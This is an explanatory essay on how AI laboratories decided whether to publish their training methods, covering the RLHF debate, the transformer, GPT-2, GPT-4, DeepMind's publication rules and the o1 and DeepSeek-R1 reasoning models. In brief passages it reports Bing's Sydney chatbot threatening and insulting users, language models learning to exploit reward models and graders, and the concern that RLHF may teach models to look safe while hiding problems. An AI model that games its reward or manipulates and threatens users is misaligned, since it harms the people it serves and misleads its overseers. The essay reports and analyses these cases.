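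If OpenAI had released ChatGPT without publishing its methods, rivals would have seen that a helpful chatbot was possible without knowing how to train one. But the method would have been hard to hide for long. Ziegler and colleagues cite a separate 2019 study by Böhm and colleagues that also trained a reward model on human judgements of summaries and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score, so the two groups came close to discovering the method independently. Former OpenAI staff could also have passed on much of the rest. Secrecy seems more likely to have delayed a well-staffed rival by months than by years. The companies that gained most from the papers were probably those with computing power but no staff experienced in RLHF.

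### Christiano's defence and the replies

Critics of RLHF mostly object to the research itself. They argue that safety researchers made hard-to-sell models commercially attractive, which drew money into AI and sped up progress towards dangerous systems. Christiano (2023) answered them in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

He writes that when he began, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with such training once models became too capable for people to judge. He wanted to get the simple version working so that others would study its failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having two models debate so that a person can judge which is right, need the same underlying techniques. As for the downside, he thought RLHF had made little difference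 to company revenues by then, that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He added that if it had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt when they found out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed much of this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, trained it for conversation and made it easy for the public to use. He thought people were mainly noticing progress that had already happened, and that they would have noticed it by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

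Christiano and Habryka both made rough estimates of the time lost. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, he estimated 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly towards more general AI and he worried about a race between Microsoft and Google. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. None of these figures measures the effect of publication, because OpenAI could have used RLHF in ChatGPT without describing it publicly.

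Habryka and Christiano differ largely because they disagree about how good ChatGPT would have been without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's measurements give Habryka some support. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. Christiano relied on a comparison of two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and the second with a reward model and reinforcement learning. He thought the improvement was modest. Neither comparison settles the matter, because a preference rate measures how often one answer is better but not by how much, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two later models.

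A company that fears embarrassment may also care more about a chatbot's worst answers than its average quality. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some of its users. Habryka took Sydney as an example of a chatbot trained without RLHF and judged it commercially unviable, but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant in the discussion blamed poor training data, noting that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Others pointed to the popularity of Character.AI, which seemed to have built its chatbots mostly from prompts and examples of dialogue. OpenAI could probably have launched a popular chatbot in late 2022 without RLHF, though it would have had less control over the chatbot's worst answers.

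Christiano thought others would soon have developed RLHF, and he pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 and whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. He expected that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialization. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organizations with no link to Christiano's work, and the only other capabilities-focused laboratory he could name was Anthropic. The work by Böhm and colleagues shows that outsiders could find the method, but LaMDA shows that a well-resourced company might still not use it in a large chatbot, even with several papers on it available. Both fit the view that RLHF was bound to come but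 might have come a year or two later.

Another commenter in the discussion argued that Christiano's research achieved nothing for safety if others would have done it anyway, and sped up dangerous technology if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has real value, as in most of science. That is right, but any harm from the same head start must be counted too. His case depends on his claim that losing a week in 2018, when few people were doing anything to reduce AI risk, mattered much less than losing a week close to the arrival of dangerous systems, when he expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work.

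He also conceded two points that may be more damaging than the criticisms he rejected. First, most of the follow-up research meant to justify RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on problems they could study with smaller models. Second, he thought the better argument against the safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough for people to give it feedback and discuss values with it, so the wish to study RLHF was itself one of OpenAI's reasons for building larger models.

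### Was it safety research?

RLHF made models better behaved in some respects. When a task required InstructGPT to stick to a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when a user asked for toxic text, because OpenAI had trained it to put helpfulness first. Bai and colleagues likewise found that models trained only to be helpful were much easier to talk into harmful answers than models also trained to be harmless. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the labellers reward, which can be far from what the researchers intended, as with the summaries copied from their sources in 2019. Critics fear that it will teach more capable models to look safe while hiding underlying problems.

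Anthropic argued in 2023 that RLHF "really" was safety research, even though it also had economic value. Its main reason was that later safety methods depended on RLHF. One example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of replacing human judgements about harm with a model's judgements based on written principles. The method starts from helpful models that Anthropic trained with RLHF (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). Anthropic also argued that more honest and controllable models can assist with safety research, and that developers will invest more in safety if it makes their products more valuable.

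The first of these reasons is true but weaker than it seems. Later safety methods also depended on pretraining and on large models, and nobody would call GPT-3 safety research for that reason. The argument about investment can also be used against publishing, because work that makes safe models profitable also makes AI profitable. A better reason for publishing RLHF is that a safety method protects people only from the models it is used on. If OpenAI had kept the method private, the behaviour of everyone else's chatbots would have depended on how soon their developers found a substitute.

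Anthropic put RLHF under "alignment capabilities", separate from the capabilities research that it generally did not publish, so in April 2022 it published its RLHF method and some of the data. It did this even though the method would help others turn their own models into commercial assistants, and in the same spring it held back the first Claude out of caution.

By 2025, RLHF had become one of several stages of training. Developers increasingly used reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check to improve models' mathematics and programming, and they let AI models make many of the judgements that had once required paid labellers. This was still broadly true in 2026. Human preferences remain useful where there is no correct answer to check, such as how long a reply should be, what tone suits a distressed user or when to refuse a request. The leading companies disclose too little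 about their training for outsiders to tell how much of it still relies on human preferences.

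## How leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods

The secrecy around training is fairly recent. Until 2022, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI described their most important language models in detail, even when they did not release the models. OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. A month earlier, Google had told its researchers to hold back their papers.

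### Google gives away the transformer

In June 2017, a team at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Most earlier language networks read text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward, which made training hard to divide among many processors. In a transformer, each token draws directly on other tokens. The network scores how relevant each one is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions.

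In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst," a network might score "ball" 2 and "dog" 1 for the word "it". If we ignore the other words, the weights are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 for "ball" and 0.27 for "dog", so the network's representation of "it" draws mainly on "ball". During training the network can calculate these weights for every token in a passage at once, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips.

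Google had commercial reasons to publish. Albergotti (2024) explains in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could go on publishing. But rivals could also read the papers. OpenAI trained its first GPT, or "generative pre-trained transformer", within a year of Google's paper introducing the transformer. The Washington Post reported in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told his staff in February 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

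The transformer may be the best example of a published method that moved the frontier, because a rival pushed it further than its inventor did. Google used transformers too, including in its search engine, but OpenAI scaled them up to GPT-3. In its antitrust case against Google, the US Justice Department argued that the company was far ahead in generative AI and held its products back for fear of losing its search monopoly, as Fortune (2023) reported. Google said it had been cautious with a dangerous technology. On either account, if Google had kept the transformer secret, the company most willing to build on it would have had to do without it, though it is hard to say for how long. Translation researchers had used simpler forms of attention since 2014, so someone else might have found the transformer within a year or two.

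### GPT-2, a withheld model with a published method

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a paper about it, but released only the smallest of its four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the others to write fake news, impersonate people in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the larger versions in stages over nine months.

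| 2019 | Version OpenAI released | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI publishes its paper |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI shares sample outputs from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University publish their own reproduction |
| November | 1.5 billion | – |

OpenAI's behaviour fits the safety motive it gave. It had no product to protect, it eventually released every version, and it spent the intervening months watching online forums for signs of misuse. It also arranged for four outside institutions to study problems such as how easily people are deceived by generated text. Some researchers were unconvinced, including Zachary Lipton, whom Whittlestone and Ovadya cite as suggesting that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Hype may have been useful to OpenAI, which announced a profit-making arm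 the following month, but OpenAI also published the method, which a company guarding a trade secret would be unlikely to do.

Lipton had a stronger case that withholding GPT-2 was futile. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown independently reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, in Munich, decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown, published theirs in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its largest model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had also withheld its training data and code, but its paper contained enough detail for the students to work from. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" no longer worked once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, because motivated people could reproduce the rest.

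The staged release of GPT-2 mainly delayed people who wanted to use the model but couldn't train it themselves. These were the people OpenAI was most worried about. In its monitoring, OpenAI found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse on public forums. Developers who wanted to build a similar model had the paper from the first day.

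Researchers at the time would mostly have approved of this combination. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people in the autumn of 2019 who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Of these, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most (59%) also wanted potentially harmful work reviewed before publication. Only 17% of the people contacted took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field.

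OpenAI treated GPT-3 much the same way in 2020, except that it never released the parameters and instead charged approved users for access. Its paper gave the number of layers, the width and the learning rate of all eight versions, along with the mix of training text. These details gave well-funded readers much of what they needed to rebuild GPT-3.

OpenAI's commercial and safety motives are harder to separate here. It said that selling access would help pay for its research and let it cut off people who misused the model. Both reasons are plausible, because once anyone can download a model, the company can't charge for it or take it back. OpenAI did not yet hide its methods for either reason. DeepMind likewise described Gopher and Chinchilla in detail but did not release them.

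### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) came out with the model on 14 March 2023. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer that learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data, and that OpenAI then trained further with RLHF. OpenAI gave no further details about:

- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the amount of computation used in training
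- how it had put together the training data
- the training method, "or similar"

It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models".

Rivals could still learn something from the report. It showed that GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from any other developer. It also described how OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss, using the formula

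L(C) = aC^b + c

C is again computation, c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used, and a and b are constants. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, and the result matched the forecast closely. It also used models trained with up to a thousandth of the computation to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. Those forecasts were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

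The GPT-4 Technical Report showed rivals that scaling laws still held for a much larger model and that cheap experiments could indicate whether an expensive run was worth paying for. But OpenAI's graphs gave computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could not tell how large the run had been. The report pointed to a promising direction but left out most of the training method.

The day after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained the decision to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that nearly the whole company had worked on GPT-4 for a very long time and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change once models made it easy to cause great harm. When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach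 to sharing research, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." The next month, according to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he told a Stanford audience that AI was not yet very capable, even though OpenAI was already closed.

According to its chief scientist, OpenAI kept GPT-4's methods secret mainly for commercial reasons. The safety motive was probably sincere, but it concerned later models. OpenAI had already predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Vincent raises copyright as another possible motive, because artists and a photo agency were already suing developers of image generators over their training data. Sutskever said that OpenAI withheld its data for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters, and he did not answer when asked whether the data included pirated material.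 Fear of lawsuits might explain why OpenAI withheld information about its data, but it hardly explains why the company also withheld the model's size and hardware.

Sutskever also blurred the difference between releasing models and publishing methods. The interviewer had asked about sharing research, and he answered that it made no sense to "open-source" a very powerful AI, which usually means letting anyone download it. A criminal could start using a downloaded model the same day, but would need a huge computing budget and a team of engineers to make use of a description of GPT-4's training. In 2023, a few large companies were best placed to use the missing details, so withholding those details protected OpenAI's lead far more than it protected the public from misuse. A stronger safety argument would have been that the details could speed up a race between those companies, but Sutskever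 did not make it in the interview.

### Google's new rules

In 2019, before ChatGPT, Google said that it generally shared its research but first reviewed the risk of abuse, Whittlestone and Ovadya report. In February 2023, Dean announced that Google's researchers could now publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

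Dean reportedly gave OpenAI's use of Google's papers as the reason. Google was also lowering its bar for launching experimental AI tools as it became stricter about papers, a combination that would be unlikely if its main worry were safety. The Washington Post's sources described a favourable reaction to the announcement, though some researchers feared that others would publish their discoveries first.

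Google merged its two AI laboratories that April, and the combined Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules again. The Financial Times reported the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Nolan's summary of the report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

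The details again suggest a commercial motive. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing poorly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which could have been useful for safety. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

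A six-month embargo is short by DeepMind's standards, since it published its Gopher paper about a year after training the model, even without such a rule. The embargo mostly hurts a rival who is about to start a training run and would have used the method in it. A university group gets the same paper half a year later. Google's 2023 rule could harm readers much more, because a paper might wait indefinitely for a product team to take an interest.

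The two motives are harder to tell apart at Anthropic. Its stated reason in 2023 was to avoid speeding up the field, but Albergotti reported in February 2024 that it held back capabilities findings "for competitive purposes". Withholding findings serves both aims, so outsiders can't infer from the policy alone which matters more.

### How well the secrets kept

Outsiders began trying to work out GPT-4's design the month it was released. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared that month, used published scaling laws to estimate that, at one supposed size, the model would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. That gap was the basis for the paper's guess that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts, only a few of which process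 each token. Google had already described such a design in its Switch Transformer paper, so rivals had a published version to start from.

In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's specifications: a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion were used for each token, trained on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so these figures imply about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, or 70 times as many as for GPT-3. OpenAI has not confirmed the specifications. If they are roughly right, OpenAI kept the outline of GPT-4's design and training secret for only four months after the release, though that outline leaves out most of what the company learned from failed experiments.

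Secrecy did not give OpenAI an obviously longer lead either. Nine months after GPT-4's release, Google announced Gemini Ultra and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. DeepMind had needed seven months after the detailed GPT-3 paper to train Gopher. The comparison is loose, because companies were spending far more on catching up in 2023 than in 2020 and might have matched GPT-4 sooner with a full description of it.

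The best-known leaks involved models. Meta had given LLaMA only to researchers, but according to Vincent, the model leaked a few weeks before GPT-4 came out. Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023)). These leaks are weak evidence of how well a company can protect a method, because a model is a file that anyone can copy in full, while knowledge of how to train one is scattered across code, internal documents and the memories of many employees.

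Employees who leave for a competitor know which ideas worked and which wasted money, even if they take no documents. Nolan reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only two. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and helped lead work on Gemini, left DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026.

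The publication rules may have driven some of them away. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the losses coincided with the stricter rules, and the Washington Post had reported in 2023 that researchers were leaving over the limits on publishing. But the staff Nolan interviewed also blamed low morale, frustration over Google's position in the race, and rivals' offers of cash and shares, so it is unclear how much the rules mattered.

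Hiring spreads knowledge less widely than publishing does. A paper reaches universities, small companies and the leading laboratories, but only a rich company can outbid Google for the head of a major project. Rich companies are also the most able to advance the frontier, so secrecy probably holds back followers and academics more than the frontier, at least while researchers can change employers freely.

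There is little sign that Google's tighter publication rules secured it a lasting lead. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, but that by August 2026 Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American models on tests of intelligence and coding. Without the rules, Google might have fallen behind sooner, or it might have kept more of its researchers.

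### Disclosure by 2026

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The first edition, in 2023, covered ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54 (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers thirteen companies. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

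Some of the fall came from changes the team made to the questions and companies between editions, rather than from greater secrecy. The total also includes facts that would not help a rival, such as a model's environmental impact, so the questions about how companies build their models are more relevant here. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on these questions as the other nine. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy. According to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Stanford's broader AI Index for 2026 found that the most advanced models were now the least transparent, and that companies disclosed little about how they trained them.

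Start-ups also publish few conventional papers. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team searched for papers led by researchers at 317 AI companies that had each reached a value of over $1 billion. More than half of the companies had never led a paper (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The count excludes blog posts and companies' own technical reports, where AI developers now describe much of their work, so it understates how much they disclose.

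Researchers who commented on the study said AI companies have weak incentives to publish their methods. A drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it safely, but an AI company often gains little from publishing. Google patented parts of the transformer, and one of the researchers noted that nobody had paid Google to use them.

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Companies have since given outside evaluators access to some of their models, but the evaluators are not always free to publish their findings. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish,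 Reuters says*. The companies were worried about their trade secrets.

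## Reasoning models, withheld by OpenAI and published by DeepSeek

After GPT-4, OpenAI kept its next major training method secret too. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a model about as good. In the four months between, other developers had access to OpenAI's model and announcement but not its training method, so what they built then gives some idea of how much progress a release alone makes possible. DeepSeek released its own model, R1, along with the paper, so later progress can't be attributed to the published method alone.

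### What OpenAI disclosed

Language models solve more problems when they write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought. GPT-4 was good at this, and OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that this skill had motivated its work on reasoning models.

OpenAI announced o1-preview in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Its main example was AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o (OpenAI's ordinary model at the time) scored 9.3% and o1-preview scored 44.6%. A stronger version called o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, scored 74.4%. Its score rose to 83.3% when OpenAI had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.

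Two graphs showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly with computation. In one, OpenAI had used the computation for reinforcement learning. In the other, it had let the finished model think longer before answering. The second graph meant that a developer could get better answers from a model without training it further.

OpenAI wrote that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that the process needed little data. The announcement did not name the algorithm or give the rewards, number of problems or amount of computation. OpenAI also hid the chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary. It wanted to monitor the model's unedited reasoning, for instance for signs of manipulation, and did not want to show users text that it had not trained to be acceptable. It also cited competitive advantage.

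Rivals now knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and kept improving with scale, but they still had to choose among many ways of doing it. For example, OpenAI might have used a separate program to search through possible next steps, as chess programs do, or trained a second model to grade each step. *o1 a technical primer*, an outsider's analysis, concluded that o1 did neither kind of explicit search and had learned to explore alternatives within its own text. DeepSeek tried both search and step grading before settling on a simpler method.

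### DeepSeek's recipe

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that the company had released the month before. They gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for accuracy and format. To check accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one or ran its code against tests. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between two markers, apart from the answer. They did not grade the reasoning itself. They avoided the kind of reward model used in RLHF because they found that, over long training, the language model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

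RLHF compares each answer's score with an expected score, which developers usually estimate with another network about as large as the language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had published in February 2024, uses an average instead. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

A = (r − mean)/standard deviation

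Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and gets 4 right, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Later in training, the model might get 12 of the 16 right. Each right answer then has an advantage of only 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, since the rarer result always counts for more.

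If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right. Subbarao Kambhampati, who refereed the paper for *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, noting that DeepSeek's base model was already a good guesser.

GRPO also limits how far one group of answers can change the model. For each answer, the training program maximizes

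min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β·KL

where ρ is the answer's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a right answer earns credit for becoming up to 1.2 times as likely, but nothing for going beyond that. The last term, β·KL, is a penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model, as in RLHF.

GRPO was probably not the main thing that rivals lacked. It was already public, and Guo and colleagues found that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), nearly matched it on a smaller model after careful tuning. GRPO needed less tuning, memory and computation than PPO.

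### From R1-Zero to R1

The team trained a model called R1-Zero with only these two rewards. The January version of the paper reports that its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and a later version gives 77.9%. With a majority vote over 64 answers, it reached 86.7%, ahead of o1's 83.3%. It was weaker than o1 at programming, with a rating of 1,444 on the competition site Codeforces to o1's 1,843.

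As training went on, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The team had not trained it on worked examples of people checking their reasoning. Kambhampati warned against reading too much into this text, because the training rewards every token of a right answer, including any dead ends.

The base model might have picked up some of these habits from the web, where Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out exposure to o1's reasoning, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. With reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. That is far below R1-Zero's score, but it shows that the method can improve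 a model that has never seen a reasoning model's output.

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make the more usable R1, the team trained the base model in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on thousands of readable worked solutions.
2. They applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
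4. They applied reinforcement learning again, this time including general requests scored by reward models trained on preferences.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since extended to cover R1, argues that the preference rewards were workable only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust. DeepSeek still used those rewards sparingly. In one of its experiments, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

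R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. On the 2025 exam, which took place after both models were trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. DeepSeek had roughly matched o1 about four months after OpenAI first announced it.

### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train six smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. These models learned to imitate R1's solutions, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, the team applied reinforcement learning directly to one of the same starting models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

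| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's solutions | 72.6% | 57.2% |

Distillation produced an AIME score more than 25 percentage points higher than reinforcement learning did, and it took the recipient much less computation. The reinforcement learning ran for over 10,000 steps of 512 answers each, so the model had to write more than five million answers. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score.

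For a developer with a modest budget, then, the released model was more useful than the published training method. DeepSeek's licence allowed anyone to train new models on R1's outputs, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted at the time. The result also suggests that OpenAI had a substantial competitive reason to hide o1's chains of thought, because rivals could have trained their own models on them.

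A developer at the frontier has no better model to imitate. Guo and colleagues similarly concluded that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. So the released model mostly helped followers catch up, while the training recipe could in principle help someone pull ahead.

### What the paper left out

The January paper described the algorithm, the rewards and the order of the stages. It also described two failures, which is unusual and may have saved readers a good deal of money. DeepSeek had tried a reward model that graded each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and to judge, and the language model could easily exploit the grader. It had also tried the tree search used in the game-playing program AlphaGo. This failed because a text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a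 good enough model to guide the search.

Many of the settings came later, in an expanded version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025. This version gives learning rates, batch sizes and the number of problems in each category, about 80,000 in total for mathematics, programming, science and logic. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one had failed to improve meaningfully on AIME, which would have been useful earlier to researchers trying the method on small models.

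DeepSeek estimated that training R1 cost $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Like most such figures, this excludes the early experiments. It also excludes the cost of the base model, which was about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek released R1's weights and the code for running it, but not the code for training it. Scientific American reported that the company had not published the training data either. In the longer paper, DeepSeek promises the data "to the public at xxx", where "xxx" is a placeholder for the address. R1's published training recipe is incomplete, but it is much closer to a full one than anything OpenAI had published since GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

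### Who had a reasoning model before the paper?

The table lists early reasoning models and Tülu 3, a closely related model. The last column marks those that came after o1-preview but before DeepSeek's paper.

| Date | Model | Developer | Training method | Between o1-preview and the R1 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | Secret | – |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | Unpublished at the time | Yes |
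| 21 November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Ai2 | Published | Yes |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Secret, but weights released | Yes |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Secret | Yes |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | Published | – |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | Published | – |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | Secret | – |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Secret | – |
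| June 2025 | Magistral | Mistral | Published | – |

Four developers presented work on reasoning models within 14 weeks of o1-preview's release, starting with DeepSeek after ten weeks. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its preview matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests, and showed its AIME score rising as it thought for longer, much as in OpenAI's second graph. *Reasoning Revealed* reported DeepSeek's own figures, in which the preview scored 52.5% on AIME against o1-preview's 44.6% and beat every model DeepSeek compared it with on three of six reasoning tests. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* (2024) noted that DeepSeek had not yet described the training in any depth.

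Tülu 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, may be the most important earlier work for judging R1's paper. Its last training stage used reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers a program could verify, though the model did not write the very long chains of thought of a full reasoning model. Ai2 published the method with its code and data two months before DeepSeek's paper, so the central idea behind R1-Zero's rewards was already public. Ai2 had not shown, however, that this idea could produce a model like o1.

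These dates suggest that well-equipped companies did not need a published method. OpenAI had shown that the result was possible and roughly where to look, and that was enough for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google. It is less clear how much they owed to OpenAI, because ten weeks seems too short to do such a project from scratch. DeepSeek had already been using reinforcement learning to improve its models' mathematics. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese publication in 2024 that keeping OpenAI's technology closed would not stop others from catching up, as Mint later reported. Companies probably responded to o1 by putting more money and people into work they had already begun. DeepSeek's January paper does credit o1 as the first model to improve answers by lengthening the chain of thought.

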